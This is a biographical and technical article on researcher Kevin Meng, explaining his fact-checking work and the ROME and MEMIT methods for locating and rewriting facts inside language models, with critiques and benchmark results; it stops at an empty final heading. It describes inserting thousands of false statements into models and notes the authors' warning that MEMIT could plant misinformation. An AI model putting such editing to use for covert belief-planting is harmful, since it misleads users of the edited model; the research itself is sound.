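# Kevin Meng: from MIT research on language models to Transluce

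## Education, early research and first jobs, 2018 to 2024

Kevin Meng is a machine learning researcher and engineer known mainly for two papers about how language models, the programs behind chatbots, store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues, introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact inside a model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023), by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands at once. People who work on AI safety also read the ROME paper. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the method's limitations, still ranked the paper among the most influential in "prosaic alignment", the part of AI safety research that deals with systems built by roughly today's methods. Meng did this work while at MIT, completed a master's thesis on it in May 2024, and then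 joined Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

### A sentence inside a language model

Given the unfinished sentence "The Space Needle is in", a language model estimates what comes next, and a good one puts most of its probability on "Seattle". A program first converts the text to numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Needle" may become "Need" and "le"), and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers.

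The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Current language models are transformers, neural networks whose layers each have two main parts, attention and an MLP (feed-forward) module. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "in" can include information from "Space Needle". The MLP module processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each part adds its output to its input vector, so the vector at every position is a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

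The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular input, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" produces different activations than another prompt would.

The input doesn't contain the word "Seattle", so the link between the Space Needle and the city must come from the model's weights. Researchers call such a link a factual association and write it as a subject, relation and object, as in (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). Nobody typed this fact in, and the model has no list of facts that an engineer could open and correct. On the MEMIT project page, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues start from the observation that a large language model contains implicit knowledge of the world but has no built-in way to update it. Interpretability is research into what happens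 inside a neural network when it produces an output. For Meng and his co-authors, that meant finding out which weights and activations are responsible for "Seattle", and whether changing a few of them would change the answer.

### Fact-checking research at UT Arlington

Meng was working with transformers before he reached university. In 2018, as a student at Plano West Senior High School in Texas, he attended a summer camp at the University of Texas at Arlington, and he stayed on afterwards as an affiliate. The research group there ran ClaimBuster, a system that scores sentences by how much they deserve fact-checking but does not judge whether they are true. Checking one claim takes a person a long time, and far more claims appear each day than anyone can check, so the scores help fact-checkers choose where to start. The Duke Reporters' Lab used them to email fact-checkers a daily list of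 the top claims from television and social media.

Meng's main work there was a new model for scoring how check-worthy a sentence is. *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (Meng, Devasier and colleagues, 2020) describes the model. Meng shared first authorship with Damian Jimenez, a researcher at UT Arlington. The model is built on BERT, a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions at once. It labels each sentence check-worthy or not, and the score is the probability of the check-worthy label. "The U.S. loses millions of lives each year to homicide" scored 0.9999, while a remark about someone overthinking the situation scored below 0.0001.

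The difficulty was the amount of data. BERT has about 110 million weights, and the group had 9,674 labelled sentences from US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016, of which 2,764 were check-worthy. A model that large can simply memorise its examples. Meng and colleagues countered this with adversarial training, a technique that other researchers had already applied to image classifiers and to an older kind of language network. For each training sentence the procedure runs as follows:

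- The model classifies the sentence normally, which gives an ordinary error, *L*<sub>reg</sub>.
- The program works out in which direction a small change to the sentence's vectors would raise that error fastest, and moves them a short fixed distance that way.
- The model classifies the disturbed version, which gives a second error, *L*<sub>adv</sub>.
- Training adjusts the weights to reduce *L*<sub>reg</sub> + λ*L*<sub>adv</sub>, where λ sets how much the second error counts.

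The model therefore has to give the right label even when its input vectors are changed slightly to mislead it. Each of BERT's input vectors is the sum of three components: one for the token, one for its position, and one for the part of the input it belongs to. The group tried disturbing all seven combinations of these components and found that disturbing only the token component worked best.

Meng and colleagues reported an F1 score of 88.7 for their new model, 4.70 points above the 84.0 of the group's previous best neural network. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that should have been flagged with the share of sentences that should have been flagged and were, here averaged over the two labels. BERT trained in the ordinary way already reached 87.8, so most of the improvement came from switching to BERT, and adversarial training, the paper's new idea, added 0.96 points.

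The result on outside data was weaker. On the test set from CheckThat!, a 2019 competition, the model fell just short of the winning entry in ranking check-worthy sentences overall (0.1625 against 0.1660), though it did better on the top ten sentences. The claim of state-of-the-art results on both datasets in the paper's conclusion is therefore a bit generous. The benchmark was also awkward because it counted a sentence as check-worthy only if FactCheck.org had checked it, which left 136 positives among some 7,000 test sentences. The winning team, from Copenhagen, had also trained its system on debate sentences that ClaimBuster had labelled.

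Meng's personal site lists two smaller projects from 2021. One was a public COVID-19 dashboard, built by a team of thirteen, that matched tweets with known misinformation and showed what was circulating in different US regions. Meng built the other, VeriClaim, alone. It combined a claim-spotter with a second BERT model that compared each selected statement with retrieved evidence, so the system tried to check claims as well as select them. Meng has written that thousands of fact-checkers use the software he developed at Arlington. The 2020 paper counts requests to ClaimBuster rather than users, reporting more than 456,000 from the Duke lab and over 47 million from the group's own projects.

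Meng won the Cutler-Bell Prize, a US award for high-school computing, for a different project, VisionRF, a neural network that takes raw radio signals and produces moving 15-point skeletons of people behind an obstruction (Baskin, 2020). The Association for Computing Machinery announced him in March 2020 as one of four winners, each of whom received $10,000 (ACM, 2020).

### MIT, NVIDIA and Gantry

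Meng finished high school in May 2020 and was a freshman studying computer science and mathematics at MIT that autumn, according to a profile by CSTA, the teachers' association that awards the prize jointly with ACM. The evidence for his later jobs is his résumé. A copy was on the web in April 2024, but he must have written it about a year earlier, because it refers to the May 2023 ICLR machine learning conference as upcoming. Anything it describes as current is best read as true in early 2023.

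From January to June 2021, Meng consulted for PathZero.AI, a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he built a computer vision system. From June to November, he was a machine learning research engineer at the chip company NVIDIA, where he designed a model of drug-target interaction (how candidate drugs act on the molecules they are meant to affect). He expected NVIDIA to deploy the work in its Clara Drug Discovery platform.

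From May to August 2022, Meng was a software and machine learning engineer at Gantry in San Francisco, where he worked on infrastructure for machine learning systems that are continually updated after release. He led the development of a search algorithm for finding "underperforming data slices", groups of inputs on which a model does worse than its average. He later worked on a similar problem at Transluce, finding AI system failures that nobody has specified in advance. That summer, he and Jagdeep Bhatia presented a workshop paper on security weaknesses in NeuralHash, Apple's system for detecting illegal images on users' devices.

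### David Bau and the start of the collaboration

Meng's résumé lists all of Meng's interpretability research in one entry, dated August 2020 to "Present", under both CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and Northeastern University. The two institutions probably appear together because of the career of David Bau, Meng's main collaborator.

Bau worked as a software engineer from 1993, at Microsoft, BEA Systems and finally Google, before starting a PhD at MIT in 2015 in the laboratory of Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher. His thesis was called *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, and much of his work in those years concerned networks that recognise or generate images. An obvious forerunner of his work with Meng is the 2020 paper *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, in which Bau and his co-authors changed what an image generator draws by altering its weights directly.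 In *Interpretable Neural Networks*, Bau explains why he finds it worthwhile to look inside these systems. He points out that people who study artificial networks have "the luxury of looking at everything that is going on", and he sees this as a new way to approach the question of how cognition works.

Meng could not have joined a group led by Bau at MIT, because Bau was a doctoral student in someone else's laboratory there and first had his own group at Northeastern. In August 2021, Bau announced that he would join Northeastern's computer science faculty in autumn 2022 (Bau, 2021, *Assistant Professor at NEU Khoury*). He spent the year in between as a postdoctoral fellow with Martin Wattenberg at Harvard, according to the CV on his lab's website.

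How Meng and Bau began working together is unclear. Meng's entry for MIT as a whole starts in August 2020, which may not be when the collaboration began. The ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first appeared in February 2022, during Bau's Harvard year. Its final version lists Meng at MIT CSAIL and Bau at Northeastern, and the later MEMIT paper lists Meng at both. In the ROME paper's acknowledgements, the team thanks Torralba and Wattenberg, Bau's supervisors at MIT and Harvard, along with Bill Ferguson, for discussions, money and encouragement. Meng, Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, a co-author at the Technion in Israel, also had an AI alignment grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Meng and Bau had funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

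### Ember Labs

In January 2023 Meng co-founded Ember Labs, a venture-backed company that set out to build what he called a next-generation database. He was on leave from MIT early that year but still counted his MIT and Northeastern research as current work. Little public information about the company exists beyond Meng's own pages. Bau Lab's *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, a student page from the autumn of 2023, lists him as "Cofounder of Ember Labs", which at least confirms that people around Bau's group knew him in that role.

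In a text on his personal site, written after the ICLR conference of May 2023, Meng says that he runs a small company that builds new kinds of databases and also takes part in research on how deep neural networks work. He adds that "these two problems are highly related" but does not explain how. He may mean that both involve storage and retrieval. A database stores records so that a query returns the right one, and somebody can correct a record without disturbing the rest. In his papers with Bau, Meng treats a language model in much the same way, as a memory that can be queried with a prompt and that an editor should be able to update one entry at a time.

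In April 2025 the site still listed Ember Labs as Meng's current occupation. This was out of date, because in March Meng, Huang and colleagues had presented a piece of software as Transluce researchers in *Introducing Docent* (2025). It is not clear when Meng left Ember Labs or what became of its database.

### The MIT thesis

Meng did complete a graduate degree at MIT. Meng (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, submitted the work for a Master of Engineering in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, and the thesis carries the date May 2024. (In the résumé he had written "M.S.", which is a different degree.)

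Jacob Andreas, who leads a language research group at MIT CSAIL, supervised the thesis. It was closely tied to Meng's papers with Bau, but Bau had been on Northeastern's faculty for well over a year by then, which is probably why he did not supervise it. Andreas was familiar with the subject and wrote *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, a 2024 conference paper, with Meng, Bau and five others.

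The thesis combines the subjects of the two well-known papers into one argument. In the abstract, Meng describes intervening on a model's activations to find the ones that determine its factual predictions. He found that recalling a fact corresponds to a "sparse, localizable computation" in the MLP weights of the GPT models he studied, a result he calls surprising. In other words, a small, identifiable part of the network is mostly responsible for linking "Space Needle" to "Seattle". He then uses that finding to insert up to 10,000 new memories into a model, and reports that the edits carry over to other wordings and leave unrelated facts unchanged.

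## ROME: finding and changing one fact in a language model, 2022

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the ROME paper, lists Meng and Bau as equal contributors. The other authors are Alex Andonian, also of MIT CSAIL, and Belinkov. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2022.

The claims became more modest between the early preprint and the conference version. The preprint, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), reported two distinct sets of neurons and proposed that one corresponds to "knowing" an abstract fact and the other to "saying" a concrete word. In its opening example, copying a single vector from a sentence about Megan Rapinoe into one about Shaquille O'Neal made GPT-2 XL predict soccer as O'Neal's sport instead of basketball. This worked at an early site, at the end of the athlete's name, and at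 a late site, just before the answer. The researchers then edited 350 facts at each site. Edits to the early MLP weights usually carried over to a paraphrase of the new sentence, while edits to the late attention weights could make the model repeat the sentence but almost never carried over.

The conference version, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, replaced "Knowledge" in the title with "Associations" and no longer mentioned knowing and saying neurons in the abstract. Its project page kept the old slogan, "Knowing differs from saying". The attention experiment moved to an appendix, with the plainer conclusion that editing late attention leads to "regurgitation". The new wording is easier to defend, because a paraphrase test can show that a change carries over to other sentences but can't settle what it would mean for a model to know something.

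### Causal tracing

Finding information about Seattle somewhere in a model's activations would not show that the model uses it. Teaching the method to a class four years later, Bau (2026) explained that a large network almost always contains whatever piece of information you look for, and that it is harder to determine which information the network uses to produce its output. He compared the experiment to transplant surgery. Researchers run the network twice on different inputs, move one piece of the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes.

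For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", causal tracing takes three kinds of run:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The program saves every activation vector, one for each token at each layer.
2. **Corrupted run.** Before the first layer, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", and leaves the other words alone. The noise is about three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors. The model has now lost much of the information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
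3. **Corrupted run with restoration.** The program adds the same noise, but at one chosen token and layer it overwrites the corrupted vector with the saved clean one. The remaining layers then run as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that one vector carried information that the answer depends on.

The program repeats the third run for every combination of token and layer, which gives a grid of effects. Write P[*o*] for the probability of the correct object *o* in the clean run, P\*[*o*] for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*<sub>*h*</sub>[*o*] for its probability when the program restores the vector *h*. Then:

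- total effect = P[*o*] − P\*[*o*]
- indirect effect of *h* = P\*<sub>*h*</sub>[*o*] − P\*[*o*]

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the right answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one vector raises it again. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for a very similar prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of the right answer was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.5, its indirect effect would be 0.499.

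Meng and his co-authors averaged these quantities over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle"), recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the damage. The grid also showed strong effects in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. These were expected because the model produces its answer there, but the earlier site at the subject's last token was a discovery. In a GPT model, each position receives information only from earlier positions, so at "le" the model has not yet processed "is in downtown". Any information it retrieves there must be about the Space Needle in general, and later layers pick out the location from it.

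The team also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. These runs restored about ten neighbouring layers at once, so the results can only locate the effect to within a band of layers.

A further experiment tested whether the middle MLP modules retrieve the fact. The program restored a clean vector as before, but kept the MLP modules at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one in higher layers still worked. This would be expected if the low-layer vector is an input to the MLP computation and the high-layer vector already contains its result. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern.

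From this, the team proposed that middle-layer MLP modules receive a vector identifying the subject and add stored properties of that subject to the running total. Attention in the higher layers would then copy the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

### The rank-one edit

Tracing finds activations, but editing a fact requires changing weights. ROME changes a single matrix, *W*, the second of the two in one MLP module. *W* multiplies an incoming vector *k* to produce an output *v* = *Wk*. Meng and his co-authors treat *k* as a key that stands for the subject and *v* as the value stored under that key. One matrix can hold many such pairs approximately. With the keys as columns of a matrix *K* and their values as columns of *V*, a good memory is a *W* that makes *WK* as close as possible to *V*. The idea goes back to models of associative memory from 1972, and Bau had already used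 it to edit image generators.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a new matrix *W′* that returns a chosen value *v*\* for the Space Needle's key *k*\*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. In symbols, it minimises ‖*W′K* − *V*‖ subject to *W′k*\* = *v*\*. This has an exact solution:

*W′* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

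Here *C* = *KK*ᵀ is the uncentered covariance of the keys, which shows the directions keys usually point in. The team estimated it once from Wikipedia text. Because *W* is already the best fit to the old pairs, only the new constraint requires a change, and the method of Lagrange multipliers gives (*W′* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*\*ᵀ for some vector Λ. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ gives the first formula, and requiring *W′k*\* = *v*\* fixes Λ. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing.

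For example, suppose *W* and *C* are both the 2×2 identity matrix, so the memory returns every key unchanged. If *k*\* = (1,1) and *v*\* = (3,1), the old output for *k*\* is (1,1), and the error to correct is (2,0). Dividing the error by (1,1)·(1,1) = 2 gives Λ = (1,0), and the edited matrix has rows (2,1) and (0,1).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the edited key | (1,1) | (3,1) |
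| (1,−1) | (1,−1) | (1,−1) |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) |

The edit works, and the key at right angles to *k*\* keeps its old value. But (1,0) overlaps with *k*\*, so its output changes too. In general, the output for any key *k* changes by Λ times (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*, so the edit also partly affects a subject whose key resembles the edited one.

Because of the covariance matrix *C*, this side effect is smaller for keys in common directions and larger for keys in rare ones. Suppose keys often point along the first axis, so that *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal instead of 1 and 1. The same edit then moves (1,0) only to (1.4,0), but it moves (0,1) to (1.6,1), compared with (1,1) under the identity matrix.

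The program must still find two vectors. For *k*\*, it runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random passages and averages the vectors that enter *W* at the name's last token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the text before the name.

The program finds *v*\* by gradient descent, changing a candidate vector in small steps while the model's weights stay fixed. It replaces the MLP module's output at the last subject token with the candidate, which it adjusts to make "Paris" more probable as the next word. A second term penalises changes in the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris but still describes it as a tower. The program alters *W* only after this search is over.

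### CounterFact and the results

The team first tested ROME on zsRE, an existing set of question-answering facts. The edited model gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases, and in 88.1% when the question was paraphrased. A version of MEND, a rival method that trains a second network to predict weight changes, reached 99.3% on paraphrases after training on zsRE data. The test was poor at detecting damage to the model's other knowledge, because its unrelated questions were so far from the edited facts that almost every method scored about the same on them as the unedited model.

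CounterFact, the team's own dataset, is harder. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. Each record also has two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is still correct, such as the Louvre, which should stay in Paris. There are three main measures:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.
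- **Generalization** is the same share on the paraphrases.
- **Specificity** is the share of neighbouring prompts on which the old, correct object is still the more probable.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. The tests used 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training on the new fact, restricted to one layer. The constrained version also limits how much any weight can change. Knowledge Editor, like MEND, trains a second network to predict the weight changes. Knowledge Neurons adjusts individual neurons that seem linked to a fact.

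| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| | Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| | Knowledge Editor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
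| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Most methods could insert the false statement, but the methods other than ROME either failed on paraphrases or gave the new answer for neighbouring subjects too. ROME largely avoided both problems. Its specificity on GPT-2 XL was 75.4, close to the unedited model's 78.1. Training MEND on CounterFact itself didn't help, because generalization rose to 97.0 but specificity fell to 5.5. The measures are fairly lenient, since the new object only has to be more probable than the old one, not the model's first choice.

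ROME had also improved since the preprint, where Meng and colleagues reported generalization of 88.6 on GPT-2 XL and 93.6 on GPT-J. The likely reason is that the final version's search for *v*\* has to make the new answer probable after many different opening passages, while the preprint's search used the bare prompt.

Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME to text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning, across 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact. They also found it somewhat less fluent, a difference the automatic fluency measure had not detected.

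### The limits of an edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge rather than a practical way to update them. ROME changes one fact at a time and in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

*But is it really in Rome?* describes an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, after which the new fact came up only when the tower's name was in the text. The model still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower", and in one case then added that it was in Rome. Asked for the famous tower in Rome, it answered with the Colosseum. ROME stores the new value under a key computed from the subject's name, so a prompt that never produces that key can't retrieve the value.

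In the post's cheese experiments, editing the model's fact about where "cheese" comes from did not affect the French word "fromage", which suggests that ROME had edited a word and not a concept. But the same edit shifted the model's probabilities for cheddar, feta and gouda, sometimes enough to change the answer. The worked example above has the same side effect if the keys for different cheeses overlap. According to the post, the results varied a lot with the prompt, so they are best read as examples and not as measured rates.

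The author also raised these points with the ROME team. The team discussed them near the end of a 2022 video interview with Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos explaining machine learning papers. According to the outline posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the interview also covers what it means to know something and where in a model it is best to edit. The question of where to edit soon became the most disputed part of the work.

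### Does an edit show where a fact is stored?

Meng and his co-authors tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, close to the site tracing had found. The researchers took this match as evidence that they had an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how". But both sets of results were averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and that is the best place to edit it, then a fact that traces to a later layer should be easier to change there.

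Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts how well editing that layer works, and found almost no relationship. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, some as late as layers 16 to 20, but editing the usual early layers still worked. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

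ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the failure at the last one. That leaves little for tracing to predict. But the result held with the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, and with a second dataset. The group also designed an editing task to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing then explained about 3% more of the variation, still far less than the choice of layer did.

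Peter Hase, the lead author, didn't set out to refute the ROME paper. He told Filan (2024), in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, that everything in it "replicated fine". His group had noticed that about 20% of facts seemed to be stored in later layers and hoped to edit those facts more successfully there. His best explanation is that every module adds to the same running total, which passes from layer to layer, so an edit can add new information before or after the point where the model normally adds the old, and outweigh it. Hase and colleagues wrote, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

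In the ROME paper, Meng and his co-authors similarly conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. If so, there is no reason to expect an edit to work best at the layer where the old fact is stored, and Hase's result is less surprising. The result still undermines using a successful edit as proof of where a fact is stored, because an edit can succeed at a layer that never stored the fact. The conjecture also doesn't fully explain the result. Hase points out that layers aren't freely interchangeable, since swapping the first and last layers of BERT lowers accuracy by about 30 points.

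The more general findings from tracing hold up better. Hase and his co-authors accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle MLP modules at the last subject token, and that ROME works better at that token than at others. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries factual information, which is a different question from where best to intervene.

Meng and Bau discussed the methods and conclusions with Hase's group before the paper came out, and the group thanked them both in the acknowledgements. Neither seems to have published a direct reply. Meng maintained the localization claim in his 2024 thesis. Bau still teaches causal tracing as a core method, and in the 2026 class he contrasted the structure it reveals with an older picture of a network as a formless "information gas".

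Later work suggests that the location also depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares four small models by blocking one layer's attention or MLP module at a time and measuring how far factual recall falls. In GPT-2 XL and a LLaMA model, blocking early MLP layers did the most harm, which fits the ROME account. In a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, blocking early attention layers also caused a large drop. But in the study's second test, which was closer to the severing experiment in the ROME paper, disabling the key attention layers in Qwen reduced the tracing effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP layers. The researchers trust the blocking test more. If they are right, Meng and Bau's account of the MLP modules fits the GPT models in the ROME paper better than it fits transformers in general.

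## MEMIT: changing thousands of facts at once, 2023

ROME could change one fact, but updating a model might mean changing thousands. When ROME was run on GPT-J again for each new fact, the results stayed good for about ten edits but were getting worse by 32. Other methods had similar limits, and the largest earlier test that Meng and colleagues cite covered 75 edits.

Their solution was MEMIT, which they presented at ICLR in 2023 with Meng as first author. Arnab Sen Sharma of Northeastern joined Andonian, Belinkov and Bau, who had all worked on ROME.

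### How MEMIT works

ROME puts a whole edit into one matrix. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, and in each layer it writes all the new facts at the same time.

To choose the layers, the team took 501 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly and repeated the tracing experiment that keeps the MLP modules in their corrupted state. Keeping them corrupted made the most difference in layers 3 to 8, so MEMIT edits all six. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, it edits layers 6 to 10.

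The program then works as follows:

1. **Find a target for each fact.** At the last layer in the range, the program searches, much as ROME does, for a change to the subject's vector that makes the new answer likely.
2. **Work out the current layer's share.** Starting at the lowest layer in the range, the program measures how far each fact's vector still is from its target. It divides that distance by the number of layers left to edit, counting the current one.
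3. **Update the layer.** The program solves one least-squares problem to find a single change to the layer's matrix that comes as close as possible to producing every fact's share.
4. **Measure again.** Changing one layer alters the activations in all later ones, so the program reruns the model before it moves up a layer and returns to step 2.

Suppose a fact needs a change of 12 and the range has three layers. (The real change is a vector of several thousand numbers.) The first layer contributes 12/3 = 4, which leaves 8. The second contributes half of that, 4, and the third contributes the last 4. This assumes that each layer contributes exactly its intended share. If the first layer contributed only 3, 9 would remain, and the target for each of the other two layers would be 4.5.

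The update in step 3 is:

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

- Δ is the matrix that the program adds to *W*₀, the layer's existing weights. As in ROME, this is the second matrix of the MLP module.
- *K*₁ contains the keys of the new facts, one per column.
- *R* = *M*₁ − *W*₀*K*₁, where *M*₁ contains the outputs the layer should now give for those keys. Each column of *R* is one fact's share from step 2.
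- *C*₀ = *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, where *K*₀ contains the keys of everything the layer already stores.

The formula comes from minimising the total squared error over the old and new pairs. If *M*₀ contains the old outputs, the best new matrix satisfies (*W*₀ + Δ)(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ) = *M*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *M*₁*K*₁ᵀ. The team assumed that training had already made *W*₀ the best fit to the old pairs, so *W*₀*C*₀ = *M*₀*K*₀ᵀ. Subtracting this leaves Δ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ) = *RK*₁ᵀ.

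Like *C* in ROME, *C*₀ protects what the layer already does with common kinds of key. The team again estimated the average *kk*ᵀ from Wikipedia text, but multiplied it by a constant λ, set to 15,000 for GPT-J. A larger λ preserves more of the old behaviour but makes the model less likely to learn the new facts.

MEMIT therefore compromises where ROME imposes an exact condition. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with *W*₀ and *C*₀ both the identity matrix, ROME moves the output for the edited key (1,1) to exactly (3,1). MEMIT moves it only to (2.33,1), but changes the output for the overlapping key (1,0) less, to (1.67,0) rather than ROME's (2,0). With *C*₀ ten times as large, MEMIT would move the output for the edited key only to (1.33,1).

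### The 2023 experiments

The team first used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J. The edited model correctly answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases, compared with 69.6% and 64.8% after fine-tuning. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, close to the 27.0% before editing. Repeated ROME edits badly damaged the model, which then correctly answered only 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones.

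The harder test was to insert 10,000 false statements from CounterFact, with the same three measures as for ROME:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| | Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| | MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 |
| | Repeated ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
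| GPT-NeoX | Unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 |
| | MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 |

MEND had high specificity only because it left the model almost unchanged. Repeated ROME scored about 50 on everything, the same as choosing at random between the old and new answers. Fine-tuning inserted the statements but ruined the model's writing. On a measure where lower scores mean more repetitive text, the model fell from 622 to 294 after fine-tuning, but only to 620 after MEMIT.

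MEMIT lost some specificity, about 10 points on each model. With only a few edits, ROME's changes carried over to paraphrases better than MEMIT's, probably because ROME forces the new value exactly. The team tested 27 relations with 300 edits each, and every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. For that relation, and for the one between a product and the company that owns it, MEMIT showed a trade-off between carrying over to paraphrases and leaving neighbouring subjects unchanged.

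Editing late MLP layers or attention modules worked considerably worse than editing the layers picked out by tracing, and editing more of those layers worked better. This supports using tracing to find the general region to edit, but not to find where a particular fact is stored, which was the point disputed after ROME.

In a more practical trial, the team inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J. Every edit succeeded, and 94% carried over to paraphrases. In another, they inserted the constellations of 289 stars, and the model's accuracy on them rose from 53% to 86%. Like ROME, MEMIT can change a fact in only one direction. The team also warned that someone could use the method to plant false information in a model.

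### Facts that follow from an edit

If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the country he lives in changes as well. CounterFact has no test for such consequences. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of several thousand edits to measure them. The evaluation counted only successful edits, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

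On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT got 29.0% of the direct logical consequences of an edit right. On questions that combined the edited fact with another fact, it scored 35.3% or 39.1%, depending on which fact came first. ROME's scores were similar. Both methods did well when a question used another name for the same subject.

More worryingly, MEMIT edits also damaged the model's knowledge of other facts about the edited subject. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling should not change who his mother is, but after MEMIT edits the model got only 39.1% of questions about facts that should have stayed the same right. CounterFact's specificity measure can't detect this damage, because its neighbouring prompts are all about other subjects.

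Cohen and his co-authors also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. Moteu Ngoli et al. (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, still describe consistency across connected facts as a weakness of MEMIT.

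### Many edits in succession

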